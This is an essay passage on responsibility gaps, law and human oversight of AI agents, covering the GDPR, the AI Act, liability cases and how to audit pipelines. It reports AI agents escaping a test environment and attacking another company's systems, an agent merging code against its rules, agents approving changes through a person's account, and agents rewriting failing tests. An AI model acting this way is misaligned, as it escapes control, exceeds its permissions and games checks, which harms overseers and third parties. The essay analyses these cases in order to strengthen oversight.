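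But correcting an agent isn't blaming it. Cooper and colleagues report that Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. An agent can write an apology, but it has no money to give back and no reputation of its own to protect, so people still have to repair the harm. Our practices can also be flexible without being fair. A company could decide to blame the engineer on duty, who might have had no more control over the fault than anyone else.

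In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) takes a more optimistic view and asks why such gaps are supposed to be a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This dispute is mostly about words. If "gap" means that somebody is missing who ought to be there, every gap is a problem by definition, and Königs's question becomes whether someone ought to be to blame for every harm that an AI system causes.

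When a complaint starts the run, probably nobody needs to be blamed for the fault. If the company tested the pipeline properly, explains the fault and gives the wholesaler its $20,000, it is hard to say what else the wholesaler needs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list several dangers of a culpability gap: people may take less care, victims may go without compensation, and angry people may look for a scapegoat. Repayment compensates the victim. The danger of carelessness remains, but it is smaller if investigators examine how the company set up the pipeline, because the company can be blamed for a careless set-up.

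The agent's weekly job is more troubling, because a company that never listed its agents' jobs could conveniently say after every accident that nobody knew. That excuse gets weaker each time. Once one such job has harmed a customer, the company knows that the next one might too, and it is at fault if it stays ignorant. The gap in responsibility may therefore exist for the first harm but be gone by the third.

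Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's comparison with bridges. A bridge may collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this if the risk was as low as feasible and nobody bore an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable. They object that engineers and regulators have established standards for bridges, but there is no agreement yet on what counts as reasonable care with AI. If only engineers set that standard, they may sincerely conclude that they did everything anyone could ask, but the people who bear the risk may disagree.

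In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. The case for this is clearest when every option wrongs somebody. Suppose an outage hits two hospitals at once and the company must choose which to restore first. An engineer who had to make that choice might feel guilty for years, even if she chose as well as anyone could. Letting a system choose could spare her that guilt without necessarily making the choice worse.

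The double payments involved no tragic choice, such as sacrificing one customer to save another, and a better test would have cost a little money. The same is true of the agent's weekly job and of most faults in the overnight pipeline. Danaher's argument could still apply to rare emergencies, but somebody would have to decide beforehand which choices to hand over, and that person would be responsible for the decision.

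### Whether people feel responsible

People who are responsible for something may not feel responsible, and may then take less care. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* argues that AI weakens people's sense of responsibility. It uses the philosopher Hans Jonas's distinction between legal responsibility, moral responsibility and a sense of responsibility, which involves thinking ahead about how one's actions may affect others.

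The article describes two studies of what makes drivers take back control of a self-driving car. In the first, people who trusted the car more were less likely to stay aware enough of their surroundings to take over in an emergency. Respondents generally accepted that they were responsible while the system was driving. But their sense of agency (how much they felt in control) did not significantly affect whether they intended to take over.

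Most of the drivers accepted responsibility, so this doesn't show that automation made people feel less responsible. It suggests that accepting responsibility in general doesn't make people ready to act on it, which may matter more to the overnight pipeline. The evidence is limited, however. Trust may go along with other traits that make people less watchful, and what drivers say they intend may differ from what they do when a car swerves.

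In Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial, the analysts mostly followed the agent's leanings but tended to see the recommendation as their own. This suggests that people can lose much of their influence over a decision and still feel it is their own, though that isn't quite the same as feeling answerable for its consequences. The analysts were also present throughout, unlike an engineer who set up a schedule and went home.

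An experiment closer to the pipeline case would randomly assign engineers to approve a fix, start a run or set up a schedule. Some would then learn that the work had caused the double payments, and the researchers would ask these engineers what they thought they owed the wholesaler. The researchers should also record how carefully each engineer had checked the pipeline beforehand, because an engineer who feels worse afterwards may not have done more to prevent the loss.

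## What the law demands of the overseer and whom it holds liable

Whether the law requires a person to take part in an automated workflow is a separate question from who must pay or face punishment if the workflow harms somebody. Neither EU data protection law nor the EU's AI Act requires anyone to approve the overnight pipeline's repair of an export button, but the company may still owe the wholesaler money for the double payments. The lender, by contrast, may have to put a person into its process even if its system makes fewer mistakes alone, and a refused applicant may still struggle to win compensation.

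### Decisions that a machine makes alone

The main EU rule already in force for the lender is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

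A company can't always avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to a person. In the *SCHUFA* case, a bank in Germany refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA wouldn't explain its calculation in detail because it regarded the method as a trade secret, and it argued that the decision was the bank's. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have had no way to get an explanation, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the bank wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

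The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions took full effect on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A lender may now generally let a machine make such decisions, including refusals, though tighter limits apply if it uses especially sensitive data such as health records. It must tell applicants about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention afterwards if they ask.

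### Does the clerk count?

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local-government innovation office and the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes two legal functions of human review. Review helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and data protection law can also require it. The lender's clerk, who confirms every refusal, matters mainly for determining whether the refusals are solely automated.

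A clerk who confirms a system's refusals without looking at them almost certainly doesn't count as meaningful human involvement. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarised its own and European guidance as requiring reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation, and not to apply it "routinely". The ICO's more recent *Meaningful human involvement* tests whether a person can really influence the decision before it applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A Monday audit of last week's refusals fails that test because it comes too late, and a clerk whose screen has only a "confirm" button fails it because she can't change the decision.

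A clerk who can overturn a refusal but never has is a harder case. Her record alone doesn't show that she isn't checking, because the refusals might all be sound. But if she handles 400 a day, at 72 seconds each, and 1 percent contain a mistake visible in the file, a careful clerk would find about 80 mistakes in 20 working days. If she has found none, the lender will have trouble showing that her involvement is meaningful. Records would help settle this, and Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* notes that the ICO's draft guidance asks organisations to record how and when a person was involved.

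That guidance is still a draft, dated 31 March and set out in the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. But the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application among the decisions with a significant effect, so the lender can't sensibly argue that the decision is too minor for the rules.

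The same UK Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence them. Under this test, the decisions of the clerk who never looks would not count as entirely automated, because she has that opportunity 400 times a day. Parliament evidently understood the difference between having a chance to intervene and taking a real part, and it chose the stricter test for lenders.

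Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many employers who automate recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it.

The UK safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so a clerk's careful review removes them. Suppose two loan applicants' files both contain somebody else's debts. If a machine refuses the first applicant, he has a right to contest the decision and have a person intervene. If a clerk reads the second applicant's file carefully, misses the same mistake and refuses him, he has no such right under these provisions. He can still ask the lender to correct the inaccurate data, but that is not the same as asking it to reconsider the loan. A lender that cares about its applicants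 should offer both of them an appeal.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act approaches oversight from another direction. It regulates "high-risk" systems, a category that, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains, includes systems that evaluate whether people are creditworthy, though not those that detect fraud. Article 14 is mostly about design, so it falls on the provider, the company that supplies the system. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to:

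- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular case
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents certain serious risks. A lender that builds its own workflow may have both sets of duties.

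None of this requires a person to approve each refusal. Article 14 normally forbids deployers of remote biometric identification systems to act until two qualified people have separately confirmed the match. The drafters could have put a person in the loop for credit too, but they didn't. A lender could probably satisfy Article 14 with a person on the loop who watches the refusals, reverses the bad ones and can halt the system, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

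Awareness of automation bias is the weakest of the five abilities. In Wu's survey, developers who had heard of problems with agents were more likely to say they approved actions without close review, so awareness may not achieve much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, also examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers. The division matters because a provider can put a warning on the clerk's screen, but only her employer decides how many files she gets each day.

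McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly who the overseer is or how to enforce the requirement. The first complaint is a little unfair, because Article 26 describes the kind of person deployers need and sensibly leaves the choice to them. The second is stronger, because both articles specify what overseers must be able to do but neither sets a share of bad refusals they must catch. A lender could therefore appoint a well-trained clerk with full authority who notices almost nothing.

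These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore launch its workflow in November 2027 and remain exempt for years. It might struggle to keep the exemption, because teams that use agents tend to replace the models inside them every few months, and a regulator could treat a replacement as a significant change.

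### Who pays when nobody decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its website chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

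The company owed the money even though no employee had approved the chatbot's sentence. A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, but they seem unlikely to disagree. The ruling depended on a finding of carelessness, though, so it doesn't settle whether a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly would be liable.

California has since ruled out the simplest version of Air Canada's defence. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Baker Botts notes. It creates no new liability. Claimants must still establish their case, and defendants may still offer evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how far others were at fault.

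If the wholesaler sued the pipeline's owner in California, the company couldn't argue that the agent acted autonomously. It could argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the double payments, or that the wholesaler should have noticed them before sending the money. The forbidden defence may be hard to distinguish from a permitted one, since "the agent acted autonomously" and "we couldn't have foreseen what the agent would do" can describe the same events. The second is close to Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap, and courts will have to decide how much of that argument the law still allows. At the least, a company must now discuss its own tests and precautions, and an investigation ought to start with those anyway.

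The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for the losses it covers. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely. A manufacturer also stays liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates or machine learning under its control. This resolves much of Matthias's problem of the learning lift, at least in cases where the lift injures somebody.

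The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and businesses can't claim. The executive who was stuck on the 34th floor and missed his meeting would therefore get nothing. Neither would the victims in the running examples, because the wholesaler is a business that lost money and the applicant lost a loan.

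A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped them. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims of this kind now depend mostly on each country's own law.

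The refused applicant can also seek compensation under the GDPR for damage that an infringement causes. The lender infringed the regulation if it had no right to automate the decision and its clerk approved the refusal without really reviewing it. The applicant must then show that the infringement caused his loss, which probably requires showing that he would have got the loan after a proper review. He could plausibly do so if his file contained somebody else's debts, but it would be much harder if his case was borderline.

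### Software that nobody reviewed

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* considers what happens if security software fails because of an error no human saw. Using the example of StrongDM, which bans human code review, it identifies three gaps. First, it is unclear whether the engineers who designed the process, the company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product would be liable. Second, it is unclear what to disclose, because a customer who learns that "satisfaction scores exceeded our threshold" has no standard for judging whether the threshold was high enough. Third, the contracts still contain the disclaimers that vendors used when engineers read every line.

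The analysis overstates the gap in liability when it argues that existing legal frameworks rest on the assumption that someone looked at the work. Product liability doesn't need that assumption, since the victim has to prove that the product was defective, not that a reviewer made a mistake. In a negligence case, a decision to have nobody review the work could be evidence of carelessness, particularly for software that controls who can open which files. Courts may find it difficult to divide the damages between the model's developer and the seller, but the victim will often be able to sue the seller first.

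The point about contracts is more serious. Because the wholesaler is a business with a financial loss, it probably has to rely on its contract with the software company. If that contract excludes liability for lost money or caps it at a month's subscription, the wholesaler may recover very little of its $20,000, even if everyone agrees that the pipeline was at fault. Stanford's analysis suggests that a confident vendor could offer a warranty tied to its test results, such as a minimum satisfaction score. No vendor had done so, partly because insurers have no category for software that only AI has tested. A customer can still ask for one, and a refusal is some evidence that the vendor doubts its own score.

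### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. No person had ordered the attack. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so a court may have to consider how far a company is liable for what its agents do on their own.

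OpenAI has acknowledged that its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The claims about fault are so far only allegations. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair objection to the choice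 of defendant, but it also makes it harder to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

California is suing under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes Bonta: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." The state's argument resembles tracing because it focuses on the company's earlier decisions about testing and monitoring rather than on the agents' choices.

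The penalties could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 incidents counted as one violation each for both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If the court counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement as a separate violation, the total could be very large. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and is seeking binding orders to change the company's practices. The orders probably matter most, because they would apply before the next incident.

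### The person nearest the machine

The California suit names organisations, but blame can also fall on one employee. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator takes the blame for the actions of a system they had only limited control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

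In an often-cited case from March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, employed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The car's software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

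The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It said Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against their growing complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash.

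Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone only partly fits this case. Vasquez was partly at fault, since she had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and the board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or soften it. But she was the only person prosecutors charged, although the board had found serious failings by Uber, which developed the automated driving system, set the rules and left her alone in the car. Anyone who knew the research on automation could have predicted that someone in her seat would stop watching. Her real fault made it easier to overlook the faults of others, which may be how a moral crumple zone usually works.

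An engineer who approves 600 changes a night has even less control than Vasquez did, because nobody could read them all. She is unlikely to be prosecuted over an export button, and her employer would normally compensate the wholesaler. The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, so the company would normally pay any fine as well. Her employer could still dismiss her. GitHub attributes an automation's code to the user who set it up, so an investigator could easily find her, but should also ask who decided that one person could handle 600 approvals.

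### Whether oversight rules protect the wrong people

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that requiring a human overseer can do harm even when everyone follows the rule. In his account, a public body may use a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees it, but the evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies expect of them. The body therefore meets the condition while most of the risk remains. Worse, the overseer's presence makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and gives its vendor and the agency's managers somebody else to blame when it fails.

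The premise about people's abilities is well supported for quick approvals, since Anthropic's testers refused so few dangerous commands, but much less so for careful review. The claim that an overseer lends legitimacy to a bad system is harder to test because it is about how institutions behave. Testing it would require knowing whether officials would have rejected the algorithm if they couldn't have promised a human check. Some people seem to think this way. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a speaker who says that too many see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is looking over it.

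Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. The lender could voluntarily adopt part of this by testing its clerks before launch on 100 files with known errors. If they caught only 15, it could no longer cite the clerks as the reason the system was safe.

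A refused applicant benefits from having a named person to complain to, since he may get nowhere with only a web form. Detection rates don't measure that benefit, but it doesn't answer Green's criticism, which is of a different job, that of the clerk who confirms refusals. She never hears from the applicant, who may not know that she exists. He needs the reviewer described in European guidance, which the ICO cites when explaining the GDPR's safeguards. Whoever reviews a contested decision must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". A lender could satisfy that guidance and still dismiss all the clerks who confirm refusals.

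## The roles that remain and what each needs to be real

A lender that dismisses the clerks who confirm loan refusals still needs people in seven other roles. Someone has to set the workflow's aim, write its standards and checks, and decide the cases it escalates. An auditor has to examine finished work. When something goes wrong, someone must be able to stop the workflow and lead the repair. The workflow also needs an owner who answers for it and a contact for the people it affects. One person can hold several of these roles, and AI can do much of the work in most of them.

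Any of these roles can exist in name only. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer. She must be able to change the outcome, and she must know enough to see when and how to act. She must also be in control of herself, including being able to concentrate on the work, and she must want to reduce the risk. The paper warns against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the overseer by default.

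A company can supply the information, time, skill and power these conditions require. It can't supply good intentions, but it can avoid punishing people who act on them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding a system should not harm the careers of people whom the company judges by their throughput. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add that oversight doesn't arise by itself, so an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. An organisation that makes these people responsible without giving them the means to prevent harm only appears to have control.

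A crude test of whether a role is real is to ask what would have gone differently last quarter if the post had been vacant. If a clerk confirmed every refusal the system issued, nothing would have changed. The test doesn't work for the person who handles emergencies, because she has nothing to do in a quiet quarter. The company needs to run a drill to find out whether she could do her job.

### A merge rule that an agent broke

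Power is the easiest of these requirements to check, because a server can enforce it. *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes Whelk, a software product that Grazier builds with agents and no human colleagues. In 108 days the project accumulated 2,364 commits (saved sets of changes), 1,551 of them with a model as co-author. The agents' instructions prohibited them from merging, but one merged on 24 September. Four days later Grazier turned the rule into a server permission, and by mid-November no agent had merged again. He left another rule, against writing comments in the code, only as a written instruction, and seven weeks after he wrote it there were about 1,200 new comments.

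Seven weeks on one person's project is a short trial, but there is a clear reason the permission held. An agent can find a good reason to make an exception to a written instruction in a particular case, but the server enforces the permission in every case. Cate (2026), in *Is the software factory working?*, reports something similar from a team of two engineers. Their agents were told from the first day to write tests for every change, but the agents did so reliably only after the team made test coverage a required check. Even then the tests could be poor, so the team added mutation testing, which breaks the code on purpose to see whether the tests fail.

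A merge permission also works only if agents can't use the person's account. At Manji's startup, agents had been approving changes through Manji's account, so a permission tied to that account would not have stopped them. A permission also can't ensure that Grazier reads what he merges. He tries to protect his attention by handling one branch at a time and keeping each below 1,500 hand-written lines.

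Agents can propose new tasks, but only Grazier can schedule them or mark them as done. He also reserves the decision to merge for himself. He advises other teams to list the decisions that stay with a person before they write any style instructions, and then to make the system enforce the list.

### The aim and the standards

The person who sets the aim needs less time than anyone else on the list, but she needs the right to decide and a way to see how the agents interpret her decisions. At the software company, a product manager might spend an hour a week reading a summary of the choices the agents made for her, such as slowing large exports instead of capping them. Her role is only nominal if agents fill the task list and she never removes or reorders anything. AI can draft options, estimate their effects and make thousands of choices that she has delegated, but for the reasons given earlier,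 it can't grant itself the authority to make them.

This role becomes more important as agents do more of the work. Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, notes that agents can now finish the abandoned projects that programmers never had time for. Someone then has to ask whether those projects are worth finishing, since even one with five users may need maintenance.

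Writing the standards takes more skill. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) calls this role "Human-on-the-Bridge". Before testing begins, an expert sets the goals and scoring rules, and adds traps for risks that the standard tests don't cover. Software then runs the tests and reports the evidence. Bousetouane's company makes such software, so it has a business interest in the idea. Even so, the role is a sensible use of an expert's time, because a test for duplicate payments that takes one afternoon to write can check every later change to the export code.

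The standards writer needs to know the field, hear about every failure, and have the power to block a release. She also needs to control the tests. If the agents can rewrite a failing test without her consent, her role exists in name only. The same is probably true if nobody can explain why the pass mark is 97 percent.

Agents can do much of the test drafting, and they may think of more cases than a human tester does. But letting them also decide whether the tests are adequate creates a problem. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a joint statement of research priorities, warns that as developers use AI to oversee AI, human operators may struggle to verify the oversight itself. The tester should therefore at least approve what counts as a failure and check the tests against faults she already knows about.

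### Deciding escalated cases

Someone who decides escalated cases needs a clear question, the evidence behind it, enough time, and a place to reply that the workflow will read. Osmani built a small demonstration workflow that correctly stopped on its first task and requested more information, but he didn't know where to put his answer. Grazier's agents must put one concrete question on the task, which then moves to his queue, and they aren't allowed to write the answer themselves.

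Agents already ask people for input quite often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of half a million completed turns (the work Claude does between starting and stopping), Claude judged that 35 percent of its stops were to offer the user a choice of approaches, 13 percent were to clarify a vague request, and 12 percent were to ask for passwords or access. These figures don't show whether it stopped at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary.

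If the person always picks the option the agent recommends, or if the workflow proceeds when she doesn't reply, the role is probably a formality. Agreement alone doesn't prove this, because the recommendations may be good, but the company can check by giving her some cases without a recommendation.

Another AI model can settle many factual questions, and a good answer can become a rule so that the same question doesn't come up again. If people have to decide every week whether to cap exports, someone has failed to update the standards. People are still needed when two aims conflict or when the workflow lacks a fact that a person can find out.

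Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a final stage of adopting AI in which people "steer by intent and monitor by exception" while hundreds or thousands of agents run. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that he put Anthropic one step short of this stage. People who monitor only the exceptions never see faults that the workflow doesn't detect, so it is the auditor's job to find those faults.

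### What an auditor can establish by sampling

An auditor must choose her own sample, preferably at random, and be able to read the full record. Suppose that a share *p* of all changes is faulty and that she notices every fault she sees. The chance that she finds none in *n* changes is

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

If a reviewer checks a sample of *n* changes and finds no faults, she can say with 95 percent confidence that the pipeline's fault rate is below about 3/*n*. A pipeline with a higher rate would produce such a clean sample less than one time in twenty.

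If an auditor samples 60 of the pipeline's 600 daily changes and spends ten minutes on each, the work takes ten person-hours a day. If she finds no faults in five days, or 300 changes, the fault rate is probably no higher than 1 percent. If she finds three, her best estimate is 1 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2 to 2.9 percent, so one week of auditing can't show whether a new checker has halved the fault rate.

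The calculation changes if she misses things. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search was whenever a trial reports no harmful effects. If an auditor notices a share *d* of the faults in front of her, her bound is

**3 / (n·d)**

An auditor who notices half the faults can therefore claim only 2 percent after the same five clean days. If she noticed only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, she could claim only about 7 percent. Planting faults lets the company estimate *d*, and a clean audit is hard to interpret without that estimate.

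She can't check enough changes to rule out rare faults in time. To show that a fault occurs in fewer than one change in 10,000, even a perfect auditor needs about 30,000 clean samples. At 60 a day, that takes 500 days and 5,000 person-hours. The pipeline would deploy 300,000 changes in that time, and about 30 of them would have the fault if it occurred once in 10,000. A fault that wipes a customer database would do its damage long before the audit was complete. To guard against rare disasters, the company has to rely on narrow permissions and tested backups instead of sampling.

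The bound also applies only to the kind of work she sampled. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing generative AI, points out that situations missing from an audit can't affect its result. Only six of the pipeline's daily changes touch the customer database, so a random 10 percent sample would include about three of them in five days. If she found no faults in those three, she could conclude only that fewer than 63 percent of database changes are faulty, which is a good reason to review all six every day. She also has to start counting again when the company replaces the model, because the earlier samples came from a different pipeline.

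### Access, independence and understanding

An auditor's role is real only if someone has to answer the auditor's reports and the pipeline's owner can't overrule them. In the procedure that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI laboratories, a failed audit pauses every release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. The team can appeal, but the pause normally stays in force during the appeal. Auditors can't examine work that they contributed to or supervised, and they rotate so that new people periodically look at each team.

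Their audits test the team's understanding instead of the quality of the code. The auditor chooses a piece of work and questions the people responsible for it for up to about 90 minutes, as in an oral exam. They can use AI to find and display things but not to produce answers, and they get too little notice to cram. No single person has to know everything, but someone must be able to explain each important part. Failure doesn't count against anyone in performance reviews. Osmani might have failed such an exam on his own project. He merged a feature for marking favourites after its tests passed, returned a few days later to adjust it, and found that he couldn't explain how it worked.

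By the same arithmetic, if a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 percent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The procedure is still a proposal, and nobody knows whether teams that pass it release fewer harmful faults. It would be excessive for a colour change in the export menu, but it might suit the few engineers who must repair the customer database in an emergency.

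AI can help auditors find more faults, though perhaps not more kinds of fault. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to provoke failures in a generative AI system, with and without AI assistance. Assistance raised their average success rate from 4.0 to 14.2 percent, but the number of failure types each person covered rose only from 2.4 to 2.6, a difference that could have been due to chance. Thirty-five people had no success with or without assistance. The study didn't test AI auditors working alone. They may well be better than a tired engineer at reading 60 changes. If so, the human auditor's job would be to choose samples that the AI auditor can't predict and to measure how much it misses.

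The lender's auditor faces a harder problem, because she can't see some errors from the file, such as a listed debt that belongs to someone else. For that kind of error *d* is close to zero, so even a thousand clean files are almost no evidence that such errors are rare. She has to contact some refused applicants and ask them to check the facts. To learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, the lender could approve a small random group of them and wait. This would cost money, but the lender has few other ways to observe its wrong refusals.

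American banks can't simply copy their usual procedures either. Bodkin and colleagues note that US regulators' 2026 guidance on managing model risk excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving".

### Stopping the workflow and leading the repair

Claude Code users tend to move from approving actions to interrupting them as they gain experience. Anthropic's autonomy study covers late 2025 and early 2026, when users still had to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for people with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9 percent among experienced users.

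Anthropic takes the higher interruption rate among experienced users as a sign that they are actively monitoring the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying they "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubles, but that is only four more interruptions per hundred turns. The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. Claude classified 32 percent of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent as reactions to slow, stuck or excessive work. The study doesn't measure how many dangerous actions people stopped, and experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks that need more input.

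The engineer responsible for an overnight pipeline is asleep while it runs, so she needs an alarm that wakes her, a summary of what has changed, and a stop switch she can use without anyone else's permission. The switch must stop the jobs that agents have created for themselves as well as the main schedule, or the agents may carry on with the work that caused the damage. If she has never used the switch in a drill or restored a backup, the company doesn't know whether her oversight would work.

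Software should stop the fastest failures, and it can also diagnose the fault and prepare a repair. Leading the repair also requires decisions such as which customers to restore first and whether to warn the rest before the cause is certain. The company can settle some of these in advance, but somebody needs the authority to make the others during the incident.

### The owner and the contact

A workflow's owner decides whether it may run. She needs a list of everything it can start, an honest estimate of its faults, and the power to change its budget or switch it off. Nobody is really filling the role if the named owner first hears of the workflow after an accident, or has left the company without being replaced.

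People given the title of overseer but no meaningful choice may not even feel responsible. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and reasonably saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash, since they could do less about it.

AI Engineer (2026), which organised a conference where Osmani spoke, summarises his argument as a distinction between evidence and a verdict. Tests provide evidence that work meets a standard, but someone must decide what that evidence justifies and remain answerable for the decision. An AI system could prepare the entire case for releasing a product, and might judge it better than the person responsible would. But it can't take over that responsibility, because it can't repay people who lose money as a result of the decision.

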